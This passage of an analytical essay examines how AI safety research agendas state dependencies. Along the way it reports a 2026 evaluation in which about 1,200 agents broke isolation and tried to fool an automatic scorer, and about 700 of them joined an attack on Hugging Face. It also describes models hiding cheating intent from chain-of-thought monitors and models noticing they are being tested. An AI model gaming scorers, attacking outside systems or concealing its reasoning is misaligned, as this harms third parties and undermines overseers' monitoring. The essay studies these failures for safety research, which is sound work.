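2. The systems and their users affect one another, so a multi/multi situation exists at once.
3. The developers designed the systems without an accurate account of these interactions.
4. Errors follow, and they threaten safety if the systems together have enough influence.

Developers can break the chain at the start by choosing not to release a system. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But this doesn't stop others from building something similar. Critch and Krueger also worry that solutions to single/single delegation could make competing developers more willing to release powerful systems.

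Systems have to share something before they can interact. If a thousand people each use a private program to translate letters, the programs interact little, but rival firms' trading programs do interact because they all act on the same prices. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a stock-market collapse that resulted from competing firms' use of such programs.

Publishing research can also make another group's AI system dangerous without either group intending it. "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES) describes a scenario in which one group deploys an AI system that manages machine-learning development but lacks a key ability. Another group then releases an algorithm, and the system learns about it and gains that ability. The system becomes prepotent, meaning that people can no longer stop its effects on the world.

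Developers who test systems one at a time can miss errors that arise only when the systems interact. Suppose every system is faultless alone, but any two have a 1 in 10,000 chance of interacting badly. A hundred systems make 4,950 pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one interacts badly is 1 − 0.9999⁴⁹⁵⁰, or about 0.39. Pairs of copies of one model probably aren't independent, because whatever goes wrong between two copies may go wrong between all of them.

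People might also prevent or correct the errors. On the optimistic view that Critch and Krueger describe, people can coordinate their use of single/single systems by ordinary, non-technical means. For example, the Montreal Protocol banned the production of CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an engineering community with no formal hierarchy governs the internet's protocols. On the pessimistic view, technology can change faster than people adapt to it, as when armies in the First World War faced machine guns with outdated tactics.

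Critch and Krueger don't predict which view will prove right. They point out that society usually learns from releasing a technology too early, but can't learn from an error that causes human extinction. This is a reason to prepare for such errors, but it doesn't make them more likely.

They also state a condition: the harm occurs if multi/multi research "does not keep pace". A breakthrough can bring forward both the release of single/single systems and the research needed to manage them, so what matters is which it brings forward more. Suppose that without the breakthrough, release is eight years away and the research will be ready in ten:

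| Case | Years until release | Years until multi/multi research is ready | Years of use without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Breakthrough mainly speeds up release | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Breakthrough mainly speeds up research | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Multi/multi research finishes sooner in both cases with a breakthrough, so the lattice's arrow is correct. But the period of danger doubles in one case and halves in the other.

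Deploying single/single systems therefore requires multi/multi research, and the arrow for this dependency would run from the end of the lattice back to the beginning. Adding it would create a cycle unless the graph had separate boxes for research on single/single delegation and the release of single/single systems.

### A large evaluation in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with many copies of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they interacted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

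About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete in the permitted way. They tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

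This supports Critch and Krueger's point about interaction. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a test of one isolated agent couldn't reveal. One agent handed out much of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to it.

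However, METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also relied on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agents doing this analysis made errors, and the investigators expect that they missed some of them.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker. One developer launched all the agents, so in ARCHES's terms this was single/multi delegation, with no rival stakeholders. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend for production, so the harm didn't depend on a release.

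The agents also weren't examples of successful single/single delegation. Their instructions told them to use only one specified method, and many started looking for ways to cheat before they encountered other agents. Communication made existing misbehaviour worse, so the incident isn't evidence that agents which serve their users well would do harm together.

One OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another. If so, training for useful teamwork weakened the isolation that the evaluation relied on. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training because that was outside its scope.

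The incident also makes the line between research and deployment harder to draw, because an evaluation, which is research, harmed an outside company. "Deployment" therefore has to include a developer's own use of a model whenever the model can affect the outside world.

Since the incident, OpenAI has decided to train frontier models without live internet access. It also tests its barriers by having its strongest models try to reach the internet or agents they should be isolated from. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Some safety work would then have to be ready before training continues, as well as before release.

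### A link that helps and harms

Work on one problem can help and harm another at the same time. The clearest case in ARCHES involves Direction 8, on digital or mathematical models of human cognition, and Direction 3, on formal verification. Critch and Krueger think that engineers may need models of human cognition to write the safety requirements they want to prove. Direction 8 is an instruction topic and Direction 3 is a comprehension topic, so this help runs against the lattice's arrows.

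An independent institution could also use the models to test a company's AI system before release, by simulating people's behaviour and checking how the system treats the simulated people. The institution must keep its models private. Otherwise the company could design its system to pass the test without making it behave well in other situations.

Formal verification has the same weakness. Developers who know every check in advance can fix what those checks find and overlook other faults. Machine-learning researchers avoid a similar problem by testing a classifier on data they didn't use to train it. Critch and Krueger therefore want testers to withhold some criteria from designers when the stakes are very high, and to use those criteria in the final decision about deployment.

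Publishing the models would thus help the people who write safety requirements and harm the people who test systems in secret. More accurate models wouldn't resolve this, because they would improve the test but also help a company that wanted to cheat on it.

If the testing institution kept the best models of human cognition to itself, researchers working on other problems would need substitutes. Critch and Krueger list several other directions that could use such models, including teaching AI systems people's preferences and designing systems that defer to people. For example, a self-driving car has to allow for a driver's reaction time when it hands back control.

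Secrecy might also fail. Even if the institution never released anything, published research on human cognition could gradually allow companies to derive the models themselves, and the tests would then lose their value.

### Training a model to hide its reasoning

Transparency research can undermine its own goal in a similar way. Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that a system trained to give convincing explanations learns to deceive people when it makes a mistake. They wanted explanations to inform users, "never to appease or convince them".

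The problem has become more practical with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, typically another AI model, can read these steps and flag suspicious ones so that people can block or review the answer. Developers often reward a model for answers that show no intent to misbehave, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that the written steps may still reveal such intent.

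 The work, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), adds that such monitoring is no panacea.

Developers could also use the monitor in training to penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), this doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour and makes models hide their intent.

Suppose a model attempts to cheat 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 attempts and misses 20. After training with the penalty, the model attempts to cheat only 60 times, but the monitor catches 15 attempts and misses 45. A developer who counted only caught attempts would see a fall from 80 to 15 and think the training was a great success. Even if the penalty halved the number of attempts, the monitor would miss more than before if its catch rate fell below 60%.

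In the graph of Hendrycks and colleagues' four groups, the effect of alignment on monitoring can be positive or negative. A less deceptive model is easier to monitor, but trying to make a model less deceptive can remove the evidence that monitors use.

One precaution is to avoid training on a model's chain of thought, which METR notes OpenAI tries to do. In the July incident, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but they didn't seem interested in manipulating their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that training may have left the agents unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, or that they got the idea from a paper about the evaluation.

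The reasoning let investigators study why agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But this finding rests largely on what the agents wrote, and a model that had learned to hide such a motive would look much the same.

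The precaution also limits how developers can respond when they see a plan to cheat in the reasoning. They can't penalise it directly and have to find another remedy, such as removing impossible tasks. The precaution also doesn't remove all the pressure on the reasoning, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers can change both. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

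### Drawing harmful links

The simplest way to show harm in a graph is to put a plus or minus sign on each arrow. Here are the two routes from single/single research to safe use by many people:

```
single/single research ──(+)──► multi/multi research ──(+)──► safe use by many
single/single research ──(+)──► early release ─────────(−)──► safe use by many
```

Multiplying the signs along a route gives its overall effect, which is positive for the upper route and negative for the lower. The drawing can't show which effect is larger, because that depends on dates like those in the table of years.

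Splitting a box in a dependency graph into smaller ones can separate its helpful effects from its harmful ones. For example, "human cognitive models" both helps and harms verification. It can be split into "build cognitive models," which helps people write safety requirements, and "publish cognitive models," which spoils withheld tests. The split makes it clear that a researcher could build the models without publishing them.

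These additions quickly make a graph crowded. Splitting each of the lattice's 12 cells into a research box and a use box makes 24 boxes, and an arrow from research to use in each cell adds 12 arrows to the original 20. If every original arrow also had a harmful counterpart, from research in one cell to use in the next, the total would be 52. Tracing effects between individual directions would take far more work, because the 29 directions form 812 ordered pairs, and assessing each pair's effect on research and on deployment would require 1,624 judgements.

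Some of those judgements would have no clear answer. Critch and Krueger think that a good theory of how agents with limited computing power make decisions would save researchers many experiments and speed up machine learning in general, but they can't say whether this would raise or lower existential risk. An accurate graph would need to mark that effect as uncertain.

Critch and Krueger write that leaving out every direction with possible negative side effects would have left them with "a very empty document". If a graph included every possible harm, nearly every box would have a minus sign, and the signs would no longer help a reader choose between directions. Their separate diagram keeps the lattice readable, but someone who looks only at the lattice will see single/single research leading to multi/multi research, and won't see that releasing the single/single results early could do harm.

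## Should an agenda state its dependencies?

Few people would make 1,624 judgements before publishing an agenda. Most writers sort their problems into groups and mention a few connections in the text. There are arguments both that they owe readers more and that they are right to stop there.

### The argument for stating them

The case for writing dependencies down has three premises and a conclusion:

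1. Some problems need results from work on other problems.
2. Researchers and funders use agendas to choose what to work on.
3. A list of problems doesn't show which ones need results from others.
4. Therefore, people who choose from a list will sometimes pick problems they can't yet solve.

Some problems depend on others, but fewer than a reader might expect. Proving that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, for example, requires a way to read its beliefs. Most of the links in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* are weaker, and the arrows in the ARCHES lattice mean only that one area helps another. Somebody who starts on the later problem in such a pair will make slower progress but won't get stuck. A supporter of stating dependencies can answer that weak links matter too. Without good evidence of what counts as a solution, two groups can both claim to have one, and no one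 can settle the question.

Agendas contain paragraphs as well as headings, and Hendrycks and colleagues use theirs to describe nine links between their four groups. The premise about lists holds for a bare list and for readers who see only an agenda's headings, for example in a summary or a funding call.

People who have to carry out everything on a list are the first to notice unstated dependencies. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentator marks up OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework on advanced AI and asks what would make it work. The commentator's first complaint is that the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated ...". This applies to its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and a safety condition on government purchases.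 The parallel with research agendas is only partial, because policymakers would have to put all the obligations into effect, while a researcher can take one problem from an agenda and ignore the rest.

### Evidence of how readers use agendas

The Alignment Project refers applicants to lists of problems from several organisations, so some people see these lists while deciding what to propose. This doesn't show how much the lists influence their choices.

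*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) makes a much larger claim for one list. According to its short history of the field, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an agenda of five problems in 2016: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions. Work on alignment, on controlling AI systems and on interpretability emerged from that agenda. But interpretability is not one of the five, and researchers had reasons to study the insides of neural networks whether or not anyone had listed it. The history therefore gives little support to the idea that readers choose what to work on by picking an item from a list.

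In 2025 a postdoctoral researcher posted a taxonomy of technical AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, with 31 topics in eight groups, and asked for corrections. One reader copied the topics into a spreadsheet and invited others to add useful pointers for each. That reader wanted a way to organize resources, and for that use clear headings matter more than stated dependencies.

The premise that agendas guide researchers' choices is plausible, but so far it rests on indirect evidence. A direct test would ask researchers how they chose their topics and whether a missing result later held them up. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked their 53 respondents for ratings.

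### Starting before a result exists

Even if readers do choose problems from lists, those who pick one too early don't necessarily waste their effort. They can assume the missing result and carry on. For example, Shah and colleagues' plan at Google DeepMind has a second line of defence, including monitoring and limits on what a model can access, that is meant to reduce harm even if the model is misaligned. Researchers can therefore develop it without waiting for anyone to solve alignment. Similarly, OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, during training and testing because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

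Suppose problem A takes three years and problem B takes two, and B needs the result of A. A field that does them in order finishes in five years. If a second team starts on B early by guessing what A's result will look like, the field finishes in three years when the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the team has to redo its work and the field still takes five years. With an even chance of a right guess, starting early on average saves one year and wastes one year of the second team's work.

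In this example an early start never delays the finish, so its only drawback is the labour it uses. A field short of time should start early, but a field short of people may do better to give the second team other work. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want mitigations that developers can put into use quickly at any point. Both views favour starting early.

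The team working on B still needs to know its assumptions, because they can turn out to be false. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a recent case. Some AI systems can now recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluators concluded their results could not be reliable evidence of its alignment. The test depended on keeping the model from noticing it, a problem nobody had solved.

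An agenda can still usefully state its dependencies by recording that work on B assumes A, though it has little reason to tell people to wait for A. A researcher can then choose an assumption that is likely to hold, and revisit the work if the assumption fails.

### The argument for leaving them out

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Researchers disagree about how the whole problem will be solved.
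2. Whether one problem depends on another varies with the plan.
3. A shared agenda has to serve people with different plans.
4. Therefore, a shared agenda should sort problems into groups and leave dependencies out.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven plans that all assume the machine-learning methods of the time. It judges each plan on four components: outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one), inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective), training competitiveness (whether developers could afford the plan), and performance competitiveness (whether the resulting system would be as useful as its rivals).

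The second premise is too strong as it stands. Any proof that a system is safe needs correct assumptions about the world, whatever the plan. Rival plans also share parts, as the titles of Hubinger's eleven proposals make clear:

| Part | What it means | Titles that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | People use copies of an AI system to help them oversee or train a stronger one | 5 |
| Relaxed adversarial training | Developers train a model against descriptions of situations in which it might misbehave | 5 |
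| Transparency tools | People inspect how the model works | 3 |
| Reward modelling | A model learns to predict which behaviour people want | 2 |

These counts are minimums, because a title need not mention every part of a proposal. A funder with no favourite among the plans could use the counts to look for research that several plans need. Four of the five proposals with amplification also include relaxed adversarial training, so a serious failure in either method would damage all four.

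Whether a document has to serve every plan depends on who writes it. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and they could hardly have agreed on one plan. A company that publishes its own agenda can choose one.

The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. If a dependency holds only under one plan, a writer can state the dependency and name the plan. Leaving dependencies out doesn't make the document neutral either, because sorting problems into categories also requires a point of view. For example, Hendrycks moved honesty from monitoring to alignment between versions of his scheme, and that changed which specialists would find it.

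A better argument for leaving dependencies out is that a false prerequisite gives everyone a reason to put off a problem, whereas a wrong heading may only send the problem to the wrong specialists. This argument is strongest when nobody knows the dependencies well enough to draw them, and one group of researchers has tried to find out whether anyone does.

### An attempt to draw the graph

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and how they relate. The project extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of "cruxes", the points a disagreement depends on. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built software that can combine people's probability estimates. One part of the map covers research agendas and what would have to be true for each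 to succeed.

The team worked out one agenda in the most detail because its supporters had published the most about it. This was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). A person who works with several AI assistants can answer harder questions than the person could alone. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole group, use copies of that model as the next assistants, and repeat. The team's conditions for success form a small graph:

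```
research done in time ───────────────────────────┐
cheap enough to train ────┐                      │
fast and cheap in use ────┼─ all ─► competitive ─┼─ all ─► IDA succeeds
no limit on ability ──────┘                      │
sound training objective ────────────────────────┘
```

"In time" means before the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, which the team defined as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. When the research will be ready depends on investment and luck, and a clear warning sign could speed up the research. The training objective is sound if every model that scores as well as possible on it is at least trying to do what its overseers intend.

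Writing down the conditions shows how much must be true for the plan to succeed. If the conditions in the five boxes on the left were independent and each had a 0.8 chance of being true, the plan would succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. They are probably not independent, since researchers with more time could also reduce the resources the method needs.

The team found several things the graph couldn't show. A sound objective is only a partial solution, because the trained model may not pursue it, and the team was unsure how such a solution would fit into a complete one. The graph also treated success as all or nothing, so a programme that missed its goal but produced useful ideas would count as a failure. The team didn't know how to represent the help such a programme might give to other agendas.

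Highly reliable agent design, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's programme, was even harder to map. The team found that people disagreed about both its value and what their disagreement was about. It posted three possible versions of the debate, but the discussion that followed reached no consensus. The map therefore has a simple placeholder for whether the research is possible, how difficult it is and whether it can be finished in time.

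Transparency research failed to fit for a different reason. The map gave each agenda a largely separate path to success, but transparency tools could contribute to several. Some boxes elsewhere in the map represent how such tools might help detect or avoid deception by a model. The problem comes from the separate paths, since one box in a graph can have arrows to many others. Category lists make the same mistake easy because they give each topic one place.

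The researchers attributed the difficulty partly to their own unfinished work and partly to the agendas, many of which did not clearly explain how the research would reduce risk. Someone who wants to leave dependencies out can take this as proof that nobody knows them yet. But the attempt also revealed that the explanations were missing, which a list of the same agendas would not have done, and the team asked other researchers to supply them.

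One researcher who replied described an agenda on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain. The researcher said the agenda would be useful mainly if human intelligence comes mostly from learning algorithms that people can understand, if somebody reverse-engineers or reinvents those algorithms, and if this happens before anyone reaches high-level machine intelligence by another route. The researcher added that its value depended mostly on which route developers took and much less on how soon they succeeded. The reply is only a few paragraphs long, and readers who expect a different route can see from it that they can skip the agenda. Someone who understands their own plan can state its conditions with little effort.

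### Safety cases as graphs of claims

A developer who wants to release a particular system also has to connect many pieces of work to one result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It presents safety cases as one way to do this, and defines them as evidence-backed arguments that cover a system only in a particular setting. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them.

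The boxes in a safety case contain claims, whereas those in ARCHES contain topics. People can provide evidence for or against a claim such as "Auditors can read this model's goals from its internal computations", but a topic such as "interpretability" can't be true or false. An arrow in a safety case means one claim supports another.

Shah and colleagues outline four kinds of argument that a model will not cause severe harm through misalignment:

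| Argument | What the developer has to show | Evidence or research behind it | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Appropriate for models of that time, but perhaps not for long |
| Supervision | People would notice harmful outputs and act in time, and the monitors would not collude with the model | Control evaluations, in which testers make a model try to cause harm | Usable in principle if control evaluations support it |
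| Incentives | Training leads the model to pursue the intended goal | Study of the training process | Hard to show for situations unlike those in training |
| Understanding | An analysis of the finished model certifies that it produces only safe outputs | Interpretability | Far off |

Any of these arguments could support the claim that the model is safe, so they are alternatives, like the two ladders in the household example. Interpretability is required for an argument from understanding but only helps with the others. This dependency is stated along with the plan it applies to, something the argument for leaving dependencies out seemed to rule out.

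The dependencies can also change as AI improves. Shah and colleagues give two arguments against harm from misuse: the model lacks the ability to help with an attack, or testers have attacked its safeguards and failed to get round them. By 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, several developers' evaluations could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Those developers can't argue that their models lack the ability, so they must rely on the second argument. Shah and colleagues had already noted that testers can measure how hard a safeguard is to break but can't yet turn this into an estimate of overall risk. Users can also remove the safeguards if a developer publishes a model's weights, so the Singapore contributors call for research on making society more resilient.

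The AI Security Institute's alignment team proposed sketching safety cases to find dependencies between research areas. A claim in a sketch that nobody can support yet shows where research is missing. However, a safety case concerns one system in one context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise defines it as an argument about deployment in a given context. Problems that arise only when many companies' systems interact, like those in the multi/multi cells of ARCHES, may therefore not appear in any one system's case.

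*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of the dependencies between the parts of a safety decision. In its example, a company called RobotCorp considers using AI coding agents to make its programmers more productive. The decision determines which system the company has to assess and in what surroundings. The risks are the undesirable ways the system could interact with those surroundings, and the safety argument has to show that these risks are acceptable.

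Some of the dependencies in the table run the other way. If RobotCorp can't show that it understands the risks of letting agents build its safety infrastructure, it may change the decision, for instance by letting the agents write only software unrelated to safety. The arrows then form a loop, but work can continue because the company makes a narrower proposal each time. A research agenda could include similar loops and mark some arrows "revise", so that readers don't mistake a cycle of corrections for a deadlock.

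### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured documentation before frontier training runs continue. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but the proposal doesn't require that, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

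The guidelines cover three technical areas, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists as alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Some of the guidelines connect the three areas, although the list looks like a set of categories. For example, the rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning applies to training but exists to support monitoring.

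Another guideline creates a circular dependency. OpenAI suggests looking for gaps in the sandboxes that contain a model by attacking them with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through a frontier training run. The run needs a secure sandbox, but the best way to test the sandbox is with a model from a run. Developers can avoid this by using checkpoints from an earlier run, and OpenAI adds that a safety analysis should come before any such test.

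The procedure for reviewing the documentation resembles an argument more than a list. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague who did not help write the case must write a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team must respond. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should start a plan to pause every affected run. To apply this last rule, the company has to know which runs rely on which claims, so it would need some record of dependencies.

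thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter article, welcomes the guidelines but worries about their "enumeration pattern". The writer calls them a good aspirational list and doubts that following all of them would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A company could complete every item and still have no argument that connects them to the conclusion that the run is safe enough. OpenAI's own description is compatible with this criticism, since it presents the guidelines as parts of a future safety case.

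In November 2026, OpenAI described how its reliance on different protections changes from stage to stage. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As people get broader access to the model, alignment and system-wide controls matter more, and a safety review has to approve each move to the next stage. A single dependency graph of these protections would be misleading unless it labeled each arrow with the stage it applies to.

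Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that later that month, OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, with reliable monitoring as the test for the first threshold. The proposal drew on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold requires. This dependency is stricter than any in the research agendas, because a missing safety result would stop the development of more powerful systems. But the proposal doesn't order the safety problems that researchers would need to solve to make monitoring reliable.

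### What recent agendas say about order

Contributors to the Singapore Consensus group research by its place in the life of an AI system. The circles in the 2025 edition's diagram overlap partly because people can choose what counts as part of the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to control if the system is the language model alone, and to development if the system includes the filter. (The caption gives area numbers one lower than those in the text.)

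The text of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* contains dependencies. Risk assessment informs development and control, and developers base major decisions on it. Work within development follows the usual safety engineering order of specifying what a system should do, designing it, and verifying that it does so. The firmest wording, that assurance "requires appropriate specification, validation, design, implementation and verification", is in the glossary, where readers looking for prerequisites would probably not start.

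This order for building one system is easy to confuse with an order for research. A developer needs to assess a model before deciding whether to release it, but researchers can study ways to control deployed models while assessment methods are still poor. The 2026 edition numbers its four areas from risk assessment to societal resilience, and a newcomer who took the numbers as a schedule would put off work that the contributors consider urgent.

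The 2026 edition also groups the same research for policymakers under seven concerns, such as cyber misuse, child safety and open-weight models, with references to the relevant sections. A reader can use these references to count how many concerns each topic bears on. The section on monitoring the AI ecosystem, meaning the wider collection of models and agents in use, appears under every concern except biological and chemical security. In a few places the note also identifies what is holding back progress. For child safety, it says the science is fairly mature and the obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. Another detection method may therefore not be the most useful contribution a researcher could make there.

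Google DeepMind's April 2025 agenda is more definite, and *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarises its order. The company first wants to be able to tell whether an AI system's answers are good, even when the system knows more than its judges. People can then use these judgements to train an aligned system, which makes the judgements an input to training in the sense used earlier, and then work out which situations the training has to cover. Dragan and colleagues add that all of this is easier if people can see how a system makes decisions, so interpretability helps but is not required.

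Shah and colleagues leave one dependency in the full agenda open. Training a model to behave well in unfamiliar situations and monitoring it in use both benefit from a model that can express uncertainty, and Shah and colleagues write that they "may even require" it. Showing that the label on the arrow is in doubt is more useful to readers than a confident label that might be wrong. Shah and colleagues also list the assumptions behind their plan and what follows from each. For example, they assume that AI abilities will not jump suddenly, so they can test their methods on today's models and correct them as they go. A reader who expects sudden jumps can then see which part of the plan to distrust.

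The forum taxonomy doesn't order its topics, so it doesn't show that safety cases depend on other work. It lists "Safety cases and assurance" in a group with four other topics: benchmarking, red-teaming, monitoring and containment. A safety case needs evidence, and those four topics are among the main sources of it. A student who picked safety cases from the list would have to find out elsewhere that the work consists largely of using results from the other four.

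A 2026 document about a narrower field does draw the dependencies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies five gaps in research on the security of agents built from language models, and states how they depend on one another. Gap 1, a lack of benchmarks for certain threats, comes before Gaps 2 and 3 because researchers need the benchmarks to measure progress on them. Gap 5, a lack of frameworks for accountability, has to close before the part of Gap 2 that concerns agents in operation. Gap 4, a certification scheme, is the only one that people could solve fully now:

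```
Gap 1 ─────────────► Gap 3

Gap 1 ──┐
        ├─ both ──► Gap 2
Gap 5 ──┘

Gap 4 (needs nothing)
```

The survey recommends closing Gap 1 first, then Gaps 4 and 5 in parallel, and then Gaps 2 and 3. Of the 120 possible orders for the five gaps, 25 respect the arrows in the drawing, and only four fit the recommendation. Certification is already solvable, so the arrows do not require it to wait until the benchmarks exist. The recommendation must therefore rest partly on something else, such as a judgement about which work matters most.

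The survey also calls Gap 1 a prerequisite, but the reason it gives is that benchmarks would let people measure the other work. By the definitions used here, that makes it an evidence dependency. Researchers could design defences for Gaps 2 and 3 today, but they would lack a good way to tell whether the defences worked. Readers can see this and disagree with the recommended order only because the survey states the dependencies and the reason for them.
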